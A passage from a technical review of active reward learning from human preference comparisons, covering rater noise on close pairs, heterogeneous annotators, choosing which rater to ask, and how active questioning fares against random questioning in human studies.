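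Haste does not seem to cause the inconsistent answers. On each controversial pair, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for their usual answers. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the inconsistency either, since the patients in one of the clear pairs differed in all five features and people were 99% consistent on it.

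Consistency did depend on how close the patients were in value. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On controversial pairs, people with smaller gaps were less consistent (a rank correlation of 0.54). The gap is a stand-in for difficulty, because nobody asked participants how hard each choice felt. It is also slightly circular, because the model includes the answers to the repeated pairs, so repeatedly switching answers pulls the gap towards zero. The slower answers are separate evidence that these choices were hard.

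So far this looks like response noise, which a Boltzmann-rational rater can imitate, but people may also have changed how they weighed the features from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, and two such models agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. For an artificial participant that followed fixed rules, they agreed on 89%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from fitting models to limited data, and the rest suggests preference noise.

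Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but people answer them least reliably. Their study did not select questions actively, so it did not measure how much these unreliable answers would reduce the benefit of active selection. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, selecting questions by information gain still outperformed selecting them at random when errors were concentrated on close pairs, so hard questions alone need not cancel the benefit.

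### Evenly balanced choices in market research

Market researchers faced this problem long before robotics researchers did. In conjoint analysis, they estimate how much buyers value each feature of a product by asking them to compare versions with different features. In the adaptive form, which dates from the late 1970s, a program picks each pair so that the two products' estimated values to the person answering are as close as possible.

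Some researchers expected this to improve the answers because they thought people find difficult pairs more interesting and spend more time on them. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, checked this using an earlier experiment on laptop bags, in which 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed list where the features varied independently. The estimated response error was 16% larger in the adaptive group.

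This is fairly direct evidence that choosing near-equal pairs can lower the quality of people's answers. But it does not apply exactly to active reward learning, because the participants rated how strongly they preferred one product instead of just picking one, and the comparison group answered a carefully designed list of questions rather than random ones.

Hauser and Toubia also found a bias that comes from reusing answers that contain errors. The program chooses the pair with the smallest estimated gap in value, but some gaps look small only because of those errors. The real gap therefore tends to be larger than estimated, and the program's corrections push the estimated values of features upwards, proportionally most for the least important features. The bias, which they put at about 12–18%, disappeared when they kept the chosen questions in a simulation but drew fresh response errors.

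*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that this bias does not matter for Bayesian estimation, because the likelihood function contains everything relevant that the data reveal about a person's values. The same argument should apply to most active reward learners, provided that their model of how people answer is correct and they keep all the answers used to choose questions. It does not address the extra errors that people make on hard pairs.

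Hauser and Toubia are more favourable to balanced pairs when people simply choose between products. The reason is visible in the standard expression for how much one choice reveals about a Boltzmann-rational rater's weights:

$$\text{information} = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p)\;\Delta x\,\Delta x^{\top}$$

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the person is equally likely to choose either option, but the information is zero if the options have the same features. The best questions therefore pair options that differ greatly in their features but are about equally likely to be chosen. For example, one clip might show much faster motion that also passes much closer to the laptop. The person can easily tell the two clips apart but has to weigh speed against distance from the laptop.

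People do not always do that weighing. In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) ran 44 experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of features and the size of the differences between options. People answered less consistently as the questions became more statistically efficient, that is, as the same number of ideal answers would give more precise estimates.

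*Are Efficient Designs Used in Discrete Choice Experiments Too Difficult* (Flynn, Bilger and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of end-of-life care preferences in which the same people answered a more efficient and a less efficient set of questions. Most people did not trade features off against each other in the efficient set, but a third of those people did in the other set. Someone who always picks the option that is better on one feature can look very consistent, so a learner would wrongly conclude that nothing else matters to them. Adding random error to a simulated rater would not reproduce this mistake.

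Harder questions can still be worth asking. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* found that the harder questions in an efficient design made people more likely to use shortcuts, especially people who could not read. The efficient design still produced more reliable information under the right conditions. It lost its advantage to a design with independently varying features when people's values were far from those assumed in creating the efficient design.

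All three studies used questions fixed in advance, so they show how people respond to highly informative questions but not what happens when a program adapts to their answers.

### The time that hard questions take

The active gain compares methods at the same number of answers, so it doesn't account for how long the answers take. If active questions took a third longer to answer than random ones, an active method that needed 25% fewer questions would save no time.

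Studies of labelling have found that people take longer on actively selected items. In *dopanim* (2024), which used photographs of easily confused animals, uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of labels, but people took almost a second longer on each image. In *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023), the method that found the most examples of a rare class also chose texts that annotators took longer to label and rated as harder. Comparing two clips is a different task, so these figures cannot be applied directly to preferences.

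Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain and stopping when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can be the time an answer takes, or it can be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Merker and colleagues make weighing features easier by telling people which ones to concentrate on, which improved the learned rewards in their user study.

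Other researchers avoid the hard pairs. *SENIOR* (2025) favours easy-to-compare clips with plenty of movement. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the pairs that raters have called too similar to judge to predict which others are likely to be ambiguous. Their program filters out many of these likely ambiguous pairs, then chooses among the rest by ensemble disagreement. Kadokawa and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a person will be able to choose between two clips. They also compare behaviour from separately trained robots so that the clips differ more.

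Filtering out too many ambiguous pairs can produce worse agents. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiments with the simulated walker, agents trained on the pairs that people agreed on most did worse than agents trained on random pairs in two of the three tasks. Filtering also makes it harder to measure the gain from active selection. If only the active method skips ambiguous pairs, it may do better because people's answers were less noisy, even if its acquisition function adds nothing. A fair test would draw the random questions from the same filtered pool.

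## What happens when annotators differ from one another

Most large preference datasets combine answers from several people. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) cites three influential projects that trained language models on human preferences and treated all the answers as one person's, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. People can disagree because some of them choose what they want less reliably than others, or because they want different things. A learner that fits one reward function and one β to everybody makes different errors in each case.

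### Careful and careless raters in one pool

Suppose all the raters in a pool follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and have the same reward function, but half have β = 5 and half have β = 0.2. The program sends each question to a random rater and doesn't record who answered. The last column of the table gives the β at which a single rater would be right as often as the pool.

| Return gap | Careful raters right | Careless raters right | Pool right | Equivalent β |
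|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 50% | 56% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 99% | 55% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 3 | above 99% | 65% | 82% | 0.5 |
| 10 | above 99% | 88% | 94% | 0.3 |

As the difference in reward between two options grows, the pool's equivalent β falls, because careful raters soon stop making mistakes while careless ones continue. Since no single β fits the pool's choices at every reward difference, the pool is not Boltzmann-rational, even though each rater is.

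Rescaling the rewards can cancel out a wrong β for a single rater, but not for a pool of raters who differ. Take three clips with returns of 3, 2 and 0. The pool prefers the first to the second by odds of 3.4 to 1, and the second to the third by 4.0 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula these odds multiply, so the pool should prefer the first to the third by 13.5 to 1. The real odds are 4.6 to 1, so no set of returns fits all three comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

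An active learner then misjudges how informative its questions are. Suppose it has estimated β = 1.2 from pairs with a gap of 1, and it considers a question where two equally likely hypotheses predict gaps of +3 and −3. It expects a wrong answer 2.5% of the time and forecasts a gain of 0.83 bits. Raters in the pool actually answer wrongly 18% of the time, so even a learner with the correct error rate would gain only 0.33 bits. If the learner recorded who answered and knew each rater's β, it would gain 0.53 bits on average. If it sent the question to a careful rater, it would gain almost the full bit, which is the basic argument for choosing the rater as well as the question.

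### When a divided pool looks undecided

Suppose all the raters have β = 1, but half want the robot to be fast and half want the mug kept away from the laptop. On question A from the mug example, the first group picks the fast clip 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time, so the answers split evenly overall. The answers would also split evenly if the raters found the two clips equally good or answered at random. A learner that had not yet asked anybody would predict the same split.

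Entropy sampling with a single reward model can keep selecting a question on which raters are evenly split. More answers only move the predicted reward gap towards zero, where entropy is highest, so the question stays at or near the top of the list. The program can use much of its budget on this question without finding a common preference, because these raters don't have one.

Information gain avoids the loop, but if the reward model can represent indifference, the learner gradually converges on the false conclusion that the raters do not care. The expected answer entropy rises to one bit and the question's score falls to zero. Ensemble disagreement fades similarly as the reward models all come to predict an even split.

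If the learner considers only the two original hypotheses, it may become confident by chance. The first two answers agree half the time, and when they do, the learner gives one hypothesis a probability of 98%. The score for asking again then falls from 0.47 to 0.04 bits, so the learner moves on to other questions even though half the raters disagree with the preference it inferred.

Asking the same person twice would expose the division, which asking two different people would not. An indifferent rater picks the same clip both times with probability 0.5, but a member of the divided pool does so with probability 0.79. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and co-workers that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that the learner needs rankings of three or more options. Such a ranking contains several comparisons by the same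 person.

Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the average reward across groups from anonymous answers. A learner can partly correct for this if each answer comes with another from the same person. Somebody still has to decide whose reward to learn. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey lists the average reward, a subgroup's reward, a separate reward for each person and a robust compromise as possible targets.

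The learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when no annotator makes careless mistakes. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But two of the three groups prefer them to either alternative, so they win 50.3% of comparisons with each and the learner ranks them first.

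A different example bears directly on active learning. Two groups of equal size assign these rewards to three replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Shirali and colleagues analyse direct preference optimization, a common way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They argue that similar conclusions hold for reward models. With unlimited data, direct preference optimization ranks replies by how often each one beats the alternatives in the dataset. Reply 2 ranks first when reply 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives, but reply 1 ranks first when reply 3 makes up 4%, even though nobody's values have changed.

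An acquisition function changes these shares, so when annotators disagree, the bias from active learning can change which reply ranks first. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity without testing an active method. They estimated rewards from a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car, and a moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed which of the four answers ranked first.

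### Learning from a rater's mistakes

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that when raters share a reward function and differ only in reliability, the most reliable rater is often not the best one to ask. A perfect oracle's answers show only which of two options is better, while a less reliable rater's mistakes also show how much better it is.

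The following calculation shows when this matters. In the middle column, the learner assigns equal probability to gaps of +1 and −1 between two clips, so either clip could be better. In the last column, it assigns equal probability to gaps of 0.5 and 2, so the same clip is better in both cases and only the size of the gap is uncertain.

| Rater's β | Gain about which clip is better (bits) | Gain about how much better (bits) |
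|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| infinite (perfect oracle) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learner should start with the most reliable rater and move to less reliable ones once it knows the order. Raters who answer almost at random are never a good choice.

This works only if the learner knows β, since a 12% error rate could come from a gap of 2 with β = 1 or a gap of 0.5 with β = 4. A learner that assumed β = 1 for a rater with β = 4 would overestimate the gap fourfold. A learner that didn't know β could still use one rater's error rates to compare two gaps, but it could not tell which of two raters to ask.

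Barnett and colleagues gave their learner every rater's β. They simulated 21 raters, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered to vegans. The learner drew a random pair of restaurants, calculated how wrong its beliefs would be on average after each rater's answer, and asked the rater for whom this error was lowest. It did this 100 times in each of 100 runs.

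Choosing raters this way beat choosing them at random, always asking the one with the highest β, and always using β = 1. The best β also fell as the learner became more certain, which is consistent with the calculation above. All the methods in this matched simulation used the same random questions, so the experiment measured only the benefit of choosing raters, not any gain from actively choosing questions.

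### Deciding when to ask as well as whom

Questions also take time and money that a program could use for its task. Freedman and colleagues include this cost in a model they call the Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step, the program either acts or asks a rater to compare two items. Acting produces an item whose value counts towards the program's score, but the program never observes that value. Asking has a cost and reveals a little about what the items are worth. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, simulates possible futures and picks the step with the highest expected total.

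In the main test, the program recommends conferences to a student. Three conferences publish different mixes of three kinds of paper, and three simulated professors can say which of two kinds is more relevant. The professors share one view of relevance but have different β values (0, 0.01 and 50), which the program is given. A version that chose which professor to ask earned more than one that got a random professor, and the random version typically failed to identify the best conference. Both versions asked about random pairs of paper types.

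These professors make the comparison easy to win. The first answers at random, and the second picks the more relevant kind of paper only 52% of the time even when the relevance scores differ by 8 points. The third is almost always right, so assigning questions at random wastes about two thirds of them. Freedman and colleagues also compared their algorithm with learners that gather answers for a fixed period and then stop. Those learners always asked the second professor, so their poor results do not show how much the fixed schedule itself hurt their performance.

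Freedman and colleagues argue that asking the second professor can sometimes be more useful, for the reason Barnett's group gave. In this example, though, a 2-point change in relevance shifts the second professor's success rate by only half a percentage point. The program would need around 10,000 answers to bring the standard error down to that size, and each run had 1,000 steps.

Freedman and colleagues also propose a way to estimate β when it is unknown. The program asks every rater about the same pair and converts each one's error rate into a β. Because the size of the gap on that pair is unknown, the method recovers only the ratios between the raters' β values. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is large next to a true value of 0.01, though Freedman and colleagues call the result accurate. Their second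 application, a vaccine trial, takes β from published accuracy figures, and its "teachers" are symptom surveys and laboratory tests instead of people.

### Working out who is reliable along the way

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates trainers' reliability while the agent learns, instead of requiring it in advance. Its simulated trainers judge whether single actions are right or wrong, so this is not reward learning from comparisons. The agent also receives the task's own reward throughout. After each episode, the program uses an entropy score to pick the most uncertain actions and sends them to the crowd. It gives more weight to trainers who seem more reliable, but does not choose which trainers to ask.

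The program alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each trainer's reliability until the estimates settle. It gives more weight to trainers whose judgements fit its current estimate of the best actions, and those trainers then have more influence on the next estimate. The task's reward helps to anchor this process because it provides evidence about good actions that does not come from the trainers. A learner that has only preferences does not have this independent evidence.

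Erskine and colleagues first tested the reliability estimates on a small version of Pac-Man, without active selection. An agent that assumed a reliability of 80% did badly when the trainers' real reliability was different, while an agent that estimated it did well throughout. The best result came from the agent that assumed 80% when that was correct. Supplying the true reliability in a simulation therefore makes a method look better than it would if it had to estimate it.

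The full test compared the entropy score with random selection, using four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. In the games, higher numbers mean faster learning. The diabetes figures are the percentage of training time that a simulated patient's blood glucose stayed in the target range.

| Task | No feedback | Random selection | Entropy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
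| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained map | 0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Diabetes, child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Diabetes, adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Diabetes, adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement in the games came from having feedback at all. Entropy selection added the most on the constrained map, and Erskine and colleagues suggest that it helps when few actions lead to success. But testing with simulated trainers favors entropy selection, because each trainer errs at a constant rate, even on the close decisions that it tends to select.

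### Reliability that depends on the topic

A single number per rater is also too simple when a lawyer judges answers about both law and music. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give every rater a separate β for each topic and choose the question and the rater together. Their score for a candidate pair of replies z and a rater with reliability β is

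$$\beta^2\, p\,(1-p)\; z^{\top} H^{-1} z$$

Here z is the difference between the two replies' features, p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers, and H is the information gathered so far. The last factor is large when the replies differ in ways that earlier questions have not covered. The first part depends on the rater and, for a fixed pair, is highest when β times the return gap is about 2.4. At that value, the rater gets such questions wrong about 8% of the time. A more reliable rater's answers are too predictable to reveal much about the size of the gap, and a less reliable rater's answers are too noisy.

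Liu and colleagues first simulated 20 raters on five topics, with known β values drawn between 0 and 2, and let each method collect 1,000 answers. Their main measure of uncertainty was about 34,000 times lower when the program chose both questions and raters than when it chose both at random. This measure multiplies the variances in five dimensions, so the ratio amounts to roughly an eightfold reduction in each. The average distance from the true weights fell from 3.30 to 1.25, but the estimates were still rough, since the true weight vector is only 1.12 long.

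The researchers then used PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The program grouped the people into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated the β values from preference data before active selection began. It then selected 5,000 answers, in batches of 50 or 100. To test each learned reward, the researchers used it to choose one of two to four replies to a question, then looked up the score a person had given that reply.

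| What the program chose | Simulation: distance from true weights | PRISM: mean human score, batches of 50 | PRISM: mean human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Question only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both still gave the best result on PRISM, but it beat random selection by only 0.5 to 1 point. Choosing questions alone cut the error by more than half in simulation, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected a large gain over random selection. On PRISM, it did slightly worse than random selection. It also scored below random selection on all nine additional benchmark tests with batches of 100, and on five of the nine with batches of 50.

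The PRISM result is not a clean test with people either. Each comparison in the data comes with one person's profile and preference, so a program that assigns the comparison to a different group needs an answer that nobody gave. Liu and colleagues say the preferences come from human scores but also that they follow their formula, so some of the answers may be simulated. Estimating β also takes labelled comparisons, which a new project would have to collect before it could choose its raters.

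Liu and colleagues report that their method tolerates errors in β. In their simulation, the results stayed stable when they added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the β values used to select questions and raters. All the errors were overestimates and, as described, affected only this selection. The test therefore provides little evidence about a learner that also interprets the answers with the wrong β.

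Another approach predicts reliability from facts about the rater. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, learned the reward and a formula for reliability together from 42,306 PRISM comparisons. The formula uses attributes such as age, education, religion and familiarity with chatbots. They had to fix the weight of one attribute in advance to separate reliability from the scale of the reward. People who were somewhat familiar with language models were estimated to be more reliable than the baseline group, as were people aged 55 to 64. Fluency in English made very little difference. The labels come from real people, but the study did not test active selection, so it can't be used to compare active selection with random questions.

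These estimates rest on the assumption that everybody shares one reward, so a group with different values can look unreliable. Suppose four fifths of the raters want speed, one fifth want distance from the laptop, and all have β = 1. If the learner adopts the majority's reward, the minority appears to pick the worse clip in question A 88% of the time. A model that allows only positive values of β would set the minority's β close to zero, and the program would stop asking them. In a model like that of Erskine and colleagues, an answer from a trainer who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite answer, so the minority's votes for distance would count as votes for speed.

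Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to ask some demographic groups less often. Checking for this requires asking the same people the same questions more than once. People in the minority would keep giving the same answers, whereas careless raters would often change theirs. The same check could help explain why Zhou and Biyik found no gain from active learning on crowd-sourced answers, since their learner could not distinguish disagreement among raters from carelessness.

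## Active against random questions when real people answer

Few studies of reward learning with people compare active questions with random ones, and their results conflict. Active questions did better than random ones in three small studies where people answered live, but not in two tests that reused stored answers from large groups.

### Scoring a learner without a known reward

Experimenters who use a simulated rater can compare the learned reward with the one they gave the rater. When real people answer, experimenters need another way to judge the learned reward, and their choice can change the size of the gain from active questions over random ones.

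One substitute is a set of held-out choices. Each person answers some extra questions, and the experimenters count how many of these answers the learner predicts. But people also make mistakes on test questions, which narrows the differences between learners. Suppose a learner agrees with a person's real preference on a share a of the test pairs, and the person answers against that preference with probability e. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the learner's measured accuracy is

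$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a)$$

If people answer 12% of the test questions wrongly (e = 12%), learners that are actually right 90% and 80% of the time would score about 80% and 73%. The gap shrinks from ten points to less than eight, so a study with people needs more test questions than a simulation to detect the same gain.

The choice of test questions can also shrink the measured gain from active learning, even with the same learner and rater. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, point out that most randomly generated clips are dull. In their driving simulation, for example, the car mostly edges back and forth. A learner that asks random questions sees many such clips, so a test full of them favors it. The researchers warn that a test set with too many clips can make random questions look as good as active ones, or better.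 For their simulated tests, they kept a clip only if its features were far enough from those of the clips already chosen.

Researchers can also train a robot on each learned reward and have people rate its behaviour without knowing which method produced it. These ratings are the closest to what a developer cares about. However, people often see only one or a few demonstrations per method, and a low rating may result from a poor planner rather than a poor reward.

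Experimenters can also ask people to state their preferences in advance, or assign preferences to them, and check the robot's behaviour against those. This gives a clear standard, but it makes people more like simulated raters, because they have a fixed rule to answer from.

Finally, experimenters can use a benchmark's own reward as a stand-in. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on people's answers and scored them by the benchmark's reward, on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. As the walking experiments showed, an agent may lose points because people taught it something the reward does not measure.

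### Live questions and stored answers

In a live test, the learner picks a question, waits for the person's answer and updates before picking the next. Each version of the learner needs its own answers from every participant, so participants usually answer only a few questions per version.

The cheaper method is to replay stored answers. The experimenters take a pool of pairs that people have already judged, hide the answers, and reveal each answer when the learner selects its pair. They can repeat this as often as they like, but a replay differs from a live test in several ways.

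The learner can choose only among pairs that somebody has labelled. In Zhou and Biyik's synthetic experiments, 60 questions were the top 0.04% of a pool of 150,000. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 labelled pairs for each of five Atari games, and 60 questions would be 3% of that pool. A learner with a small pool has to ask less informative questions, which reduces any gain over random questions.

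Repeating a replay also reuses the same people's answers. A new random seed changes the learner's starting point and the order of its questions, but if a worker misjudged a pair, every run that selects that pair gets the same wrong answer. The spread between seeds is therefore weak evidence of how a different crowd would have answered. In a live study, each participant provides a new sample of how people respond.

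A replay does keep the errors that people make on close pairs, unless somebody has filtered the hard pairs out.

### The same learners on a program's labels and a crowd's

Zhou and Biyik's test of five learners is the most direct comparison of simulated raters and real people, although it replays recorded human answers.

Their own learner, PreferenceEKF, adapts the extended Kalman filter, which roboticists use to infer hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of each quantity and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related. In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantities are the weights of a neural network that predicts reward, and each answer is a measurement. If p̂ is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first clip, and y is 1 if the rater does and 0 otherwise, the filter changes its estimate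 μ of the weights to

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K\,(y - \hat p)$$

The Kalman gain, K, is larger when the weight estimates are uncertain and when p̂ is close to 0.5. It is almost zero when p̂ is close to 0 or 1, so an answer that contradicts a confident prediction hardly changes the weights. This should protect the learner from careless answers on easy pairs, but it also slows the correction of confident but wrong predictions.

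The network has thousands of weights, so a full covariance matrix would have millions of entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions. To find these directions, the program saves 200 snapshots of the weights while training the network on eight warm-up answers, then extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. The covariance matrix then has 40,000 entries, and the program can draw as many plausible reward models from it as it needs to calculate information gain.

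The other four learners represent uncertainty differently. One is an ensemble of five networks. Another uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, and treats the variation in its predictions as uncertainty. The third uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. The fourth uses last-layer sampling, which trains the network normally and then draws many plausible versions of its final layer.

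For each run, Zhou and Biyik summarised the log-likelihood of the held-out answers over the whole learning curve in one number (higher is better). They compared the active and random versions over 12 seeds. The last two columns of the table combine their reported differences, so they may contain rounding errors.

| Learner | Active minus random | p-value | Active version's distance behind active PreferenceEKF | Random version's distance behind active PreferenceEKF |
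|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – | 0.01 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On these synthetic labels, the ensemble gained by far the most from active questions, but it still did worse with them than PreferenceEKF did with random questions. PreferenceEKF may also gain slightly from active questions, but 12 seeds were too few to confirm this.

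Even these gains depended on the acquisition function. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, neither of the two best learners did better with active questions than with random ones. The learned rewards also differed considerably in how well they predicted answers, but agents trained on them all performed about equally well.

These results probably come from the noisier of the paper's two synthetic raters. Zhou and Biyik explain that they chose PreferenceEKF's noise setting to cope with wrong labels, and they mention the perfect oracle only in a sentence introducing the human experiment. If the rater was noisy, three of the learners gained from active questions even though some answers on close pairs were wrong. In that case, people making the same kind of error about as often would not explain why the gain disappeared in the human experiment.

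For the human test, Zhou and Biyik replaced the program's labels with the crowd's answers from Uni-RLHF. They again used 12 tasks, but with five seeds each. None of the learners predicted held-out answers well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They show the results in a graph but don't report the differences or test their significance.

On synthetic labels, the ensemble's gain was about five times the standard deviation between runs, so five seeds should have been enough to reveal a gain of that size in the replay. PreferenceEKF's gain was only 0.6 standard deviations and could easily go undetected with five seeds. The replay is therefore good evidence that the ensemble's large gain did not carry over to these labels, but weak evidence about small gains.

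Zhou and Biyik also tested the learners on recordings of real robot arms, but the labels came from a program, not from people. The program always ranked a successful attempt at a task above a failed one.

### Why the gain may have disappeared

Whether conflicting preferences in the crowd removed the gain, as Zhou and Biyik suspect, depends partly on how Yuan and colleagues collected the labels.

The researchers paid about 100 workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and let them call a pair a tie. Each worker received a task description, standards for judging it and five examples with the researchers' explanations. The researchers mixed in pairs they had judged themselves, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the researchers'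 own 98% of the time.

These steps push workers towards a single standard, so the workers should disagree less about values than an unguided crowd would. However, the 98% comes from a driving task that was not part of Zhou and Biyik's test. Workers may have found it much easier to agree on a safe left turn than on which of two stumbling robots was running better.

Zhou and Biyik also note that PreferenceEKF's beliefs form a single bell curve, and suggest that a filter whose beliefs can have several peaks might handle a crowd's answers better. This seems unlikely to be enough, because the ensemble and last-layer sampling are not limited to a single bell curve and they also fitted the crowd's labels poorly. A belief with several peaks still describes uncertainty about one reward function, and answers from two groups with different values require a model with two.

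The poor fit may have hidden a gain from active questions. Suppose a learner could at best predict 90% of the labels in one dataset and 75% in another, with the errors spread evenly over the pairs. Guessing gives an average log-likelihood of −0.69 in both. The best possible score is −0.33 in the first and −0.56 in the second, which leaves room to improve by 0.37 and 0.13. If active questions sped up learning by the same proportion in both, the gain would be only about a third as large in the second. Any unpredictability in the labels has this effect, whether it comes from conflicting values, carelessness or hard pairs.

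The learners may also have been unable to represent what the workers were judging. Zhou and Biyik's reward models score each moment separately and add up the scores, which may not capture how people react to a fall. PreferenceEKF's results are also sensitive to its noise setting, which suited synthetic labels with 5–10% errors. If the crowd erred more often, the filter would have given each answer too much weight, but that cannot explain why the other four learners also failed.

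Experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that the crowd's labels contain a usable signal. They compared agents trained on these labels with agents trained on a scripted rater's labels, using their most reliable training algorithm and a simple reward model fitted to everybody's answers at once.

| Tasks | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 73.7 | 73.3 |
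| Ant in a maze | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 53.5 | 49.3 |

In each of five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better than those trained on scripted labels. But with a different training algorithm, the crowd's labels led to much lower scores than scripted ones on the walking, running and hopping tasks (51.9 against 74.8). Agents can also score well on some of these tasks by copying good recordings, so the table overstates how much they learned from the labels.

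Yuan and colleagues' full collection covers an average of about half a million time steps of behaviour per task, and a learner that stops after about 60 answers sees only a small part of that. Plausibly, a single reward can fit the crowd's answers fairly well when there are many of them, but the first few dozen are too noisy to teach the learner much. An active learner would then have little information for choosing its next question. Zhou and Biyik could check this by continuing the replay for several hundred answers and seeing whether the active and random curves separate.

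### Live tests with one person at a time

The clearest gain with people comes from a much smaller problem. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had ten people teach a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it was not given the targets' locations. Each person first gave each target a different score from 2 to 9, then compared pairs of shots.

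The learner modelled the reward as a Gaussian process. This model assumes nothing about the shape of the reward function except that similar shots have similar rewards, and it tracks the learner's uncertainty about every combination of speed and angle. One version chose its questions by information gain and another drew them at random. A third also used information gain but assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle.

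Each version asked 15 questions. Five more random questions formed the test set, and all 50 questions appeared in shuffled order. The robot then took the best shot according to each learned reward. People rated the shots from 1 to 9, in no fixed order, so that the order would not reveal which method produced each shot.

| Learner | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
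| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the active Gaussian process over the random one were statistically significant, but the accuracy figures rest on only 50 answers, five from each of ten people. The active version predicted 37 of them correctly and the random version 31. The ratings make the result more convincing because they measure something different and also favour the active version. The test questions were also chosen at random, which Bıyık and colleagues' own warning suggests would favour the random learner if anything.

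In the third version, active questions were not enough. A weighted sum always gives its highest reward to a shot at the edge of the robot's range, so this learner kept asking about extreme shots and could not learn to aim at a target in the middle. Its results resemble those of the misspecified learners in earlier sections. The study did not test a weighted sum with random questions, so it cannot show whether choosing questions actively made this learner worse.

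The study's conditions favoured active learning. Only two features mattered, each learner dealt with one person, and that person had written down a score for every target before answering. Active questions also beat random ones in the paper's matched simulation, where the rater's noise followed the learner's formula. The simulation therefore correctly predicted which kind of question would do better with people, although it used different tasks.

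A larger live study tested when to ask as well as what to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), 22 people supervised a simulated car on a crowded motorway. As it drove, the car could prompt them to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or moving one lane to the right. Participants stated their preferred speed and lane beforehand, and the researchers told them to answer consistently.

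The program scored each candidate question by its expected value of information, which is an estimate of how much the answer would improve the car's driving. It asked the highest-scoring question only if the score exceeded a threshold. Myers and colleagues made this score practical to compute by preparing the car in advance for many possible sets of preferences, so that an answer changed only the probability of each set.

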